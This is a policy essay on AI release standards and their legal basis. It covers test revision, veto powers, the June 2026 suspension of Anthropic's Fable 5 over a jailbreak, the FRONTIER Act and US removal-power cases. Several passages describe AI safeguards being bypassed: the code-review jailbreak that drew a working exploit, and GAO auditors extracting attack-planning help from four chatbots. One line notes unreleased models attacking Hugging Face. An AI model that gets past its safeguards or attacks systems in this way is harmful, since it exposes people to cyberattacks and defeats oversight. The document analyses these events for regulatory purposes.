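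Lane suggests comparing a standard with a different one instead of with no standard. An AI standards body could do this at each revision by running the old and new versions together and recording which one better predicted later incidents. It would need to start collecting data before the new version took effect. Lane also recommends independent evaluators, which seems wise because the drafters would otherwise be evaluating their own work.

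### The case against frequent revision

Frequent changes to a standard make it hard for developers to plan, since a company might spend months preparing a model for one version and then face another. The body could reduce this problem by applying the version in force when the developer submits its model, with an exception for urgent dangers. Developers also need to know which dangers the tests cover and how strict the pass mark is, and those can stay fixed while the tasks change. They don't need to know every task in advance, and they shouldn't if the tests are held out.

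Each revision also requires staff time, software and legal advice, which large companies can afford more easily. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for the biggest developers. These limits protect small developers but not small testing organisations, which might have to rebuild their tools every quarter. If they gave up, only a few large assessors would remain. A public body could help by giving every licensed assessor the same testing software.

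Every review is also a chance to lobby. Companies can send experts to all of them, while campaigners and academics have to choose which to attend. Public attention is also uneven. The interim rules in GAO's review drew from one to more than 120,000 comments each, and a change to a hacking test would probably be near the low end. But rare reviews give companies more reason to fight over each one because more is at stake, while automatic triggers would leave less to lobby about.

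The most serious objection to a fast procedure is that officials could use it to weaken a standard before anyone noticed. In April 2025 a presidential memorandum told agencies to complete some repeals without notice and comment where the good-cause exception allowed it. Developers could weaken their own frameworks in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act gives a large developer 30 days after a significant change to its framework to publish a justification, so it could relax a limit and release a model before explaining why, provided the new framework still met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

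Abandoning fast revision would leave the body with tests that no longer measure anything, so it makes more sense to control which changes can go through quickly. For each revision, the body could run its reference models through the old and new versions of the test and publish which ones pass each. If a model that failed the old version passes the new one, the change would need full notice and comment first, unless the body could show that the old result was a mistake. A stricter version could take effect at once but would expire after a year unless the body had heard and answered developers' objections.

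## When should a standard stop a release?

However quickly a body replaces its tests, they will change little unless a bad result has consequences. Suppose a guideline allows a model at most three successes in 153 attempts to break into a simulated network, and a new model manages five. Staff first check that the model had the tools the guideline requires and did not find any of the answers online. They then write a finding, let the developer respond, and record what the developer does. These steps are much the same whatever legal force the guideline has, but that legal force determines whether the developer can release the model anyway.

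### From advice to veto

The weakest kind of guideline is published advice, where the body announces the five successes and leaves the release decision to the developer. Customers may then avoid the model, but only if the body is free to publish, which CAISI was not for much of 2026.

A duty to comply or explain is slightly stronger. The developer must either improve the safeguards or publish its reasons for not doing so. Advisory sentencing guidelines work in a similar way, except that a judge, unlike a developer, has no financial stake in the decision.

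Under a rebuttable presumption, the five successes would count against the model unless the developer produced better evidence. The developer might show that the model succeeded only four times in 400 further attempts, or that a new safeguard blocks the method the model used. Weighing such evidence takes far more expertise than counting successes. The EU uses a similar presumption to decide which models pose systemic risk, but not to decide which ones developers may release.

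A condition leaves the developer free to release a model that fails the standard but withholds some benefit. The government could refuse to buy such models, or could protect developers from some lawsuits only if their models pass. Refusing to buy can hurt a developer beyond the lost government sales. In a dispute over Anthropic's wish to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. That decision didn't involve a test result, which suggests officials might use such a condition for reasons unrelated to the standard.

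A veto keeps the model off the market until it passes or the body changes its mind.

### OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June 2026, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, OpenAI published "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI", a plan for a federal framework. Khan (2026) reviewed it provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in a paper with the same title.

OpenAI wants Congress to require developers to have their most capable models evaluated by CAISI before public release, once CAISI has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response to them, which amounts to a duty to comply or explain. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

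Khan objects that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harm, but a lawsuit can't undo a catastrophe. She grants that avoiding a single government censor between a company and the public is a respectable reason for the design. Anthropic took the opposite view eight days later, proposing a testing regime in which the government could block or reverse a release.

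### Proof, deadlines, internal use and appeals

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose the limit is a 5% success rate and testers make 59 attempts. A developer that must show with 95% confidence that its model is below the limit can do so only if no attempt succeeds. A body that must show with the same confidence that the model is above the limit needs at least seven successes. Any result from one to six proves neither case, so whoever bears the burden loses. Even a model with a true rate of 10%, twice the limit, would produce a result in that range about 62% of the time.

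Deadlines raise a similar problem, because any rule for what happens when the body runs out of time will favour either the developer or caution. OpenAI's blueprint favours the developer, and so does Gottheimer's American AI Security Act once its single extension has expired. Aircraft certification favours caution, since a new design has to wait. Khan suggests a time-limited extension, which seems a sensible compromise as long as the body can't keep renewing it.

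The length of the deadline also limits what testers can learn. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft of the order gave the government up to 90 days with a model, that some industry officials wanted 14, and that the signed version allowed 30. If attempts last five hours and testers run them one at a time, 14 days is enough for 67 attempts, 30 days for 144 and 90 days for 432. Running attempts in parallel helps, but drawing out a model's full ability takes skilled people, who are harder to add.

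If a standard applies only at public release, a developer can use a dangerous model inside the company for months without passing an evaluation. OpenAI's blueprint ties the compulsory evaluation to public release and leaves internal use to periodic assessments. But one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. A requirement for internal use is hard to time, because researchers use a model from the first day of training. The body could require a model to pass before it first works unattended on the company's own systems.

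A developer whose model fails needs written reasons and a way to appeal to someone other than the official who blocked the release. The appeal should examine whether testers followed the standard, because repeating the test would give a dangerous model another chance to pass by luck. The appeal also has to be fast, since a model delayed for a year will be obsolete.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

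The US government stopped a release in June 2026 without settling any of these points beforehand. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which was public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners. Anyone who got past Fable's safeguards might therefore gain the hacking skills that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. As the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues, a risk of that size from another technology could justify intervention.

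Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.

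A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 pm it had switched both models off for everyone.

The two sides disagree about how much warning there was. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem, according to Fortune (2026). A senior White House official told Politico, as relayed by the privacy association IAPP, that officials had spent hours begging the company to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign of concern about exporting Fable. These accounts are compatible, because the calls took place over a few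 hours on one Friday and so gave the company little warning.

There was other pressure besides the jailbreak. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that could use Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

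The evidence about the jailbreak itself looks weak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that Lutnick's letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Amazon and the government also had the evidence and could check it.

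Anthropic also argued that recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt new releases across the industry. Later evidence supports this. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that in covert tests that spring, government auditors got past the safeguards of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT and got help planning an attack from each in under 12 hours. A release standard therefore has to separate minor jailbreaks from serious ones. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much effort an attack takes and how easily someone could find the technique. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low for added ability.

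The role of CAISI's tests in the decision is unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that no other department had needed to review the letter. Transformer describes a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which CAISI's results seem to have had little influence.

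CAISI had a clearer role in ending the suspension. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had prompted the suspension. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

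On 26 June, Lutnick let named organisations use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power, in return for a working relationship or at least alongside one.

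The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the courts might not have upheld the suspension. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but his letter covered all foreign nationals. The department also had to treat answering a user's question as releasing the model's technology, although the user never sees the weights or the code. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers.

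### The delay of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. A source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

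OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout, and on 26 June it confirmed that customers would need government clearance (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official denied that there had been any approval and insisted that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

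That correctly describes the executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing. But Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path. Developers therefore receive requests that are officially advice but could be enforced with a veto. This may be the worst combination for them, since a company can't easily appeal a request it was free to refuse.

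### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give the Commerce Secretary a statutory emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". An independent verification organisation that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

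The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold one and decide. The Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order, but could also choose the hearing officer. A final order would require a written finding of the facts and reasons, which the Secretary would have to publish, with redactions if necessary.

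A developer could challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days and could overturn an order that was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that test, a judge asks whether the Secretary's reasoning was defensible, not whether the decision was right. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who violated it wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

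Under the bill, a court could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, unless the developer claimed that the order or the law behind it was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, the developer might never get an ordinary court hearing. The suspension of Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar suspension could end before a judge looked at the evidence, although Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

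The most useful protection may be a clause that makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. An administration might avoid the clause by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreign spies. But it would struggle to use the emergency power for a jailbreak like Amazon's, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk requires the prospect of very serious harm and covers help with cyber weapons only if that help isn't publicly available.

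An order also works only if the developer can switch the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, would require developers to maintain ways to do this, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### The case for a mandatory gate, and its costs

Emergency powers still leave release as the default. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide before a model's release whether to block it. He wants every frontier model to pass a review first. Either CAISI, with at least $100 million a year in funding, or IVOs could run the reviews. Trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get models early, and any decision to block a release would have a time limit.

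Sexton compares AI models to medicines, nuclear technology and cars, but cars are a poor example because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. His better argument is that the White House can already stop a release, so Congress would replace an improvised veto with a predictable one. He doubts that officials would have treated a similar jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the same way.

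Delay is the most obvious drawback, and Sexton concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 five months after Fable 5, so a separate 30-day review would take up about a fifth of the time between them. The delay would be shorter if the review overlapped with the developer's own final tests. Early access for defenders would also help, because they could use the model to repair their systems while everyone else waited.

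A standard that can stop a release could also favour large firms. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a frontier developer. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* focuses more on a shortage of assessors, which could keep a new company waiting until its money ran out. These are good reasons for the government to do the testing itself, free of charge. Khan thinks that is feasible because there are only about five frontier developers.

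Foreign and open-weight models are a harder problem. The United States can stop a company from selling a model to Americans, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, was among the models that reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report. The best open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones at cyberattacks, so blocking an American model for a year over its hacking skills would achieve little, though blocking it for a few weeks could give defenders a useful head start. The case for a longer block is much stronger when the developer plans to publish the weights, because the government can't reverse the release.

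The risk of political misuse is the most serious objection. An administration that disliked a developer could fail its model, and a statute would give that decision a firmer legal basis than Lutnick's letter had. Sexton admits that giving CAISI the final say would invite White House interference. But the events of June show that misuse can happen without such a statute. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. A statute could at least require the same tests for every developer, published reasons and a prompt hearing before a judge.

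The burden of proof could also shift from the developer to the body over time. If a model failed to meet the standard, its release would be delayed for 30 days unless the developer could show that the result was wrong. To delay the release any longer, the body would have to prove to a court that the model was dangerous.

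## Does the US Constitution allow one body to hold these powers?

A body that delays a model's release, even for 30 days, uses government power over a private company, and the US Constitution limits who may hold that power. Congress makes the laws, the president carries them out, and the courts decide disputes about them. An AI standards body that wrote a release standard, tested models against it and ruled on the results would do something like all three. James Madison, who helped draft the Constitution, warned that a free constitution fails when the same people hold the whole power of two branches.

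American agencies have combined these functions for more than a century, and the Supreme Court has usually allowed it, so the combination is fairly safe in law. Keeping the body independent of the White House is much harder, because since June 2026 the president has been able to dismiss the heads of most such agencies at will.

### *Mistretta v. United States*

In December 1987 a federal grand jury in Missouri charged John Mistretta over a cocaine sale. He pleaded guilty to one count, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison under the new sentencing guidelines. Mistretta argued that the guidelines were void because the Constitution didn't allow a body like the Sentencing Commission. Trial judges around the country had disagreed on this, so the Supreme Court took the case before the appeals court had ruled. In January 1989 it upheld the Commission by eight votes to one. Justice Harry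 Blackmun wrote the majority opinion, which appears in Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases*.

Mistretta said Congress had handed over too much of its law-making power. Under the non-delegation doctrine, Congress can let another body fill in the law only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" for that body to follow. Blackmun thought Congress had supplied much more than that. The 1984 Act set out the purposes of punishment, listed seven factors for ranking crimes and 11 for classifying offenders, and banned the use of race, sex and several other characteristics. It also told the Commission to start from the average sentences judges were already giving. The Commission still had to decide which crimes courts had punished too leniently or too harshly. Blackmun accepted that this was a matter of policy, but he thought an expert body was especially suited to such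 intricate work.

Mistretta also objected to the Commission's place in the judicial branch. He argued that it gave judges political power but also weakened them, because they had to share the work with non-judges and the president could remove them from the Commission. Blackmun replied that the Commission wasn't a court and decided no cases. Judges had always decided which sentence suited which crime, so their branch gained nothing when the Commission took over part of that work. Congress could revoke any guideline, and the public could comment on the drafts. The guidelines restricted only judges' sentencing and didn't directly regulate the public's conduct.

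Blackmun admitted that it was "somewhat troublesome" to require judges to serve on the Commission. But judges had taken on outside work since the country's earliest years. John Jay negotiated a treaty with Britain while serving as the first chief justice.

### Scalia's "junior-varsity Congress"

Justice Antonin Scalia was the only dissenter. Teaching American History's *Mistretta v. United States* reproduces his opinion, in which he called the Commission "a sort of junior-varsity Congress" and argued that Congress can never give away its power to make laws. In his view, an agency may write rules only as part of carrying out a law, and a court may do so only as part of deciding cases. He objected that the Commission neither carried out laws nor decided cases. Its only governmental power was to write guidelines, which had the force of law because a higher court would reverse a judge who ignored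 them.

Dissenting in Mistretta v. United States (1989), Justice Scalia predicted that Congress would create more expert bodies to make unpopular decisions for it, such as a commission of doctors and perhaps a few moral philosophers to decide when hospitals could withdraw life support. A commission of computer scientists that decided how much catastrophic risk to accept in exchange for faster drug discovery would closely fit his prediction.

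Scalia's dissent is a weaker objection to a hybrid body than it first appears, because he objected to a body that only made rules. On his view, an agency that also tested models and enforced the results would be easier to justify under the Constitution, since its rules would then be part of carrying out a law.

William Kelley's *Justice Scalia, the nondelegation doctrine, and constitutional argument* contrasts the dissent with Scalia's opinion in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), which upheld a very broad grant of power to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Congress had told the EPA to set the air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". According to FindLaw, a lower court had struck this down because the law didn't explain how much of each pollutant was too much. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that objection, which critics could also raise against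 a capability threshold.

### Which of the reasons apply to AI

Of Blackmun's reasoning, the part about delegation applies best to an AI body. Congress could list the dangers that the body must test for, the factors it must weigh and the considerations it must ignore. A starting point would be harder to provide. The Sentencing Commission could begin with the average sentence for robbery, but there is no average level of accepted risk for frontier models, so Congress would have to settle more of the policy itself or leave more of it to the body.

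Justice Blackmun's reasons for allowing a rule-writing body in the judicial branch mostly don't apply to AI release standards. Judges have never decided whether a company may release software, so letting a judicial-branch body write a release standard would give that branch a new power. Judges also have no special knowledge of the subject. And a release standard tells private companies what they may do, which is the kind of regulation Blackmun said the sentencing guidelines avoided.

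Congress could easily copy the checks that reassured Blackmun by keeping the power to revoke a standard and having the body publish drafts for comment. But he also relied on the Commission not deciding cases, and an AI body that ruled on developers' test results couldn't use that defence.

Pepperdine School of Public Policy's text also shows that the Commission's independence did not much worry the majority. Blackmun described the Commission as an independent agency "in every relevant sense" whose members the president could remove only for good cause, which was an ordinary arrangement in 1989.

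### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress began creating independent regulators in the late nineteenth century. *American Constitutionalism* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) describes how bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates competition, received a little independence and a great deal of power to make policy. The independence came largely from removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that Franklin Roosevelt had wrongly fired an FTC commissioner for political reasons. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress and the courts and used no executive power of its own.

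In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and said only that their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the firings by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to one president and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully carried out. Roberts reasoned that a president needs help to do this and must therefore be able to dismiss officials he no longer wants to answer for. He traced this reading to debates in the first Congress in 1789. He then found that the FTC used executive power when it wrote rules with the force of law, enforced them in its own hearings, and sued companies in federal court.

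An AI body with a binding release standard would do at least the first of these. Roberts made it hard to argue that filling in the details of a law is a legislative task. In his view, an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out an instruction from Congress against private parties. That would include setting capability thresholds, requiring tests and ordering delays to a release.

The best argument for the ruling is that it gives voters someone to hold responsible. If an agency lets a dangerous model through, voters can punish the president who chose its leaders, but they can't vote out a commissioner with a seven-year term. Roberts also doubted that independence keeps politics out. He argued that an agency free of the president often becomes more dependent on Congress.

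The decision doesn't forbid a single agency from writing rules, investigating and deciding cases. Roberts noted that in earlier disputes of this kind, the Court had struck down the removal clause and left the rest of the agency intact. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Court didn't settle whether it would do the same for the FTC, or whether such agencies' past actions remain valid.

Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but was uneasy about the result. Congress had given these agencies wide powers to write rules and judge cases, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, but the president now controls those powers. A company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation and then face a hostile rule from another. Congress would also struggle to take the powers back, because the president could veto a bill to do so. This is a strong reason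 to define a new AI agency's powers narrowly in the original statute.

### *Trump v. Cook* and the Federal Reserve

The Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently on the same day. By five votes to four, the justices refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, one of the bank's governors, while her lawsuit continued. He had tried to fire her in August 2025 over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. She was the first governor a president had tried to fire in the bank's 111-year history, according to *Trump v. Cook* (2026).

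Roberts also wrote this opinion. He explained that the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816, operated outside the president's control because the founders feared political manipulation of money. The Federal Reserve follows in that tradition. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) quotes his remark that even the appearance of independence is "key to the Federal Reserve's design".

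The decision also limited when and how a president can remove a governor. A valid cause must show that the governor is unfit for the post, and a president's wish for a more agreeable replacement isn't enough. Before removing a governor, the president must explain the evidence, give the governor a way to respond and set a deadline for the response. But the majority didn't fully define "cause", and Semafor reported that this leaves room for Trump to try again.

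Lawyers disagree about how firmly the case protects the bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) says the Court held that the protection is constitutional. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) says the Court hasn't definitively resolved the issue. The disagreement arises because the justices were ruling on a temporary request, and Roberts addressed the constitutional question in reply to a dissent. Since five justices endorsed his reasoning, lower courts will probably follow it.

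Supporters of an independent AI body could argue that it resembles a central bank. Its test results would have little value if people suspected that the White House had edited them, and a politically convenient release could do irreversible damage. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why the reasons for protecting the Federal Reserve should apply only to monetary policy.

But the majority based the exception on history, and a frontier AI agency has no counterpart from the founding era. The closest parallel might be measurement, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to fix the standard of weights and measures. That is a poor precedent for independence, since the national standards laboratory that became NIST has belonged to an executive department since Congress founded it in 1901.

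### What the majority left open and what the dissent feared

Roberts didn't define the outer limits of executive power, but he accepted that Congress can create bodies without any, and gave the Boy Scouts, which Congress chartered, as an obvious example. More relevant to AI, he cited *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which distinguished the power to sue people from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body with only investigative and informative powers may simply be helping Congress, and Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. He also cited Scalia's dissent in *Mistretta* for the point that a body outside all three branches might be lawful if it had no governmental power.

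The majority also left open the position of specialised courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges don't have the lifetime tenure of ordinary federal judges. It didn't discuss whether Sentencing Commission members keep their removal protection. The members have a fair argument for keeping it, since they issue advisory guidelines to judges and sentencing has never belonged mainly to the president.

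Other bodies can't count on an exception. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* records that members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their removal. In December 2025, an appeals court ruled against one of them, a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mainly hears appeals from government employees. DLA Piper notes that the Supreme Court declined to hear her case the day after it decided *Slaughter*. A refusal of that kind sets no precedent, but it is not an encouraging sign for other agencies.

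Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the Constitution leaves this choice to Congress and the president, who had made it together for about 140 years. She wrote that accountability to the president is valuable, but so are continuity and impartial judgement. She also denied that independent agencies were outside his control, since he usually chose the chair, influenced the budget and could still dismiss anyone who neglected the job.

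Her practical warnings are directly relevant to AI. A rule that no party may hold more than a bare majority of seats does little if the president can fire everyone from the other party. The FTC, for example, was down to two commissioners, both Republicans. Long terms offer little stability if he can cut them short. She listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, among the agencies at risk. If she is right about that board, an office that investigated AI incidents might also be at risk, even though Roberts distinguished investigation from enforcement.

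The dissent also warned that the ruling could apply to ordinary staff. An 1886 precedent lets Congress protect lower-ranking officers from dismissal, and the majority didn't overrule it. But Roberts wrote of a chain of command down to the "lowest officers", and the government's lawyer had conceded that the logic applies to them. Gillian Metzger, a professor of administrative law, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over almost all federal employees.

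### How much Congress may hand over

Congress must give the body adequate instructions, whoever runs it. The Supreme Court applied that rule in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides how much telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. A campaign group objected that Congress had not capped these payments.

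Six justices upheld the scheme. Congress had specified whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it should support, and had told the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for those purposes. That word set both a minimum and a maximum, so Congress didn't need to name a figure. The case also dealt with the private company that helps the FCC run the fund, and that part of the ruling matters more for industry-funded bodies.

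The FRONTIER Act would easily pass this test. Rep. Trahan's office describes the Under Secretary's rule-making power as narrow, and the bill measures catastrophic risk in deaths, injuries and dollars, which is more precise than "requisite to protect the public health". A law that only told an agency to make frontier AI safe would probably also survive today, but courts would strike it down first if the doctrine became stricter.

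That could happen. Gorsuch and two other justices dissented in the FCC case, and in *Slaughter* he urged the Court to enforce the limits on delegation now that the president controls so much delegated power. He didn't persuade a majority, but the law firm Paul, Weiss says his opinion could prompt new challenges.

A separate rule, the major questions doctrine, already restricts agencies that claim sweeping powers under old or vague laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required an agency claiming an "extraordinary" regulatory power to show clear authority from Congress. NIST therefore couldn't safely rely on its long-standing work on voluntary standards to require a licence for frontier models. If Congress explicitly authorised a licence, the doctrine would be little obstacle.

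### Who decides what the law means

Until 2024, judges often had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear law if the reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which a herring-fishing company challenged a rule that made it pay for government observers on its boats. The Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what a law means.

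How much authority an agency has to interpret an AI statute now depends largely on how Congress drafts it. If the Under Secretary decided that the FRONTIER Act's undefined phrase "loss of control" covered a ten-second escape, a developer could challenge that reading in court, and the judge would not have to defer to it. Congress could avoid this by telling the agency to define the phrase by rule. *Loper Bright* allows Congress to leave such choices to an agency, and judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sensible reasons.

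The decision affects the scientific work less. Judges still generally defer to an agency's findings of fact if the evidence supports them. A finding that a model broke into a simulated network five times in 153 attempts is factual, so a developer challenging it would have to show that the testers had been careless or unreasonable.

*Loper Bright* also makes a standard somewhat more stable, because once a court has settled what a phrase means, a new president's appointees can't replace that meaning with another plausible one. This would make it harder for an AI agency to adapt an old law to new technology, but also for the White House to reinterpret that law for political reasons.

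### Who may appoint the experts

The Constitution's Appointments Clause covers anyone who holds a continuing government post with significant authority. The president must nominate the most senior of these officers, and the Senate must confirm them. "Inferior" officers are those whose work a more senior officer directs, and Congress can let the president alone, a court or a department head appoint them.

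The FRONTIER Act relies on that second route, because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary. This works only if the Under Secretary has a real superior. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found that some patent judges had too much power for inferior officers, because no senior official could review their decisions. It fixed this by letting the head of the patent office review them. If Congress made the Under Secretary's rules final and protected the Under Secretary from dismissal, the Under Secretary would probably count as a senior officer and need Senate confirmation. Under *Slaughter*, the Under Secretary would then lose the protection from dismissal.

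The closest precedent for an expert AI panel is the US Preventive Services Task Force, a group of volunteer doctors who rate screening tests and preventive medicines. Most health insurers must cover the highly rated ones free of charge. Although the law describes the task force's members as independent, the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) because the Health Secretary could dismiss them at will and block a recommendation before it took effect. Experts can therefore write recommendations that become binding, as long as someone who answers to the president can block them.

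### Four designs under these rules

| Rule | Executive agency | Advisory commission | Body in the judicial branch | Commission that proposes laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | President can dismiss its leaders at will | Congress can probably require good cause | Unsettled | Congress can probably require good cause |
| Delegation | Valid if Congress gives it a principle to follow | No problem, because advice binds nobody | Probably invalid if it regulates developers | No problem, because Congress passes the text |
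| Unclear law | Courts decide, unless Congress leaves the choice to the agency | Rarely matters | Courts decide | Courts interpret the law that Congress passes |
| Appointments | President and Senate choose the head; a department head can choose supervised deputies | Congress can choose members | President and Senate, as for the Sentencing Commission | Congress can choose members |

### What an executive agency can keep

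Only the executive agency could bind developers on its own authority, and it is also the design the president could control most. A fixed term still helps somewhat, because the president needs the Senate's approval for a successor when it ends. But the president can dismiss the official early and leave an acting one in charge, and the White House removed one head of CAISI after four days. Having several commissioners may even be a disadvantage, because dismissals could leave too few to vote. Vacancies once stopped the Sentencing Commission from amending its guidelines for lack of a quorum.

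Independent funding protects an agency from Congress more than from the president. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve without a yearly vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In early 2025, the bureau's acting head, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau wouldn't take its next payment. A law ordering an AI agency to carry out particular tests would be harder to evade than one that only made money available for them.

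A duty to publish is probably the most valuable protection left. *Slaughter* lets the president replace officials but not cancel obligations that Congress has written into law. Suppose a statute required the agency to publish its findings on every frontier model, except classified details, within 30 days of finishing a test. The White House could still dismiss the director, but the next director would have the same duty, and a court could order publication. CAISI had no such duty, so nobody could have enforced one when its reports paused.

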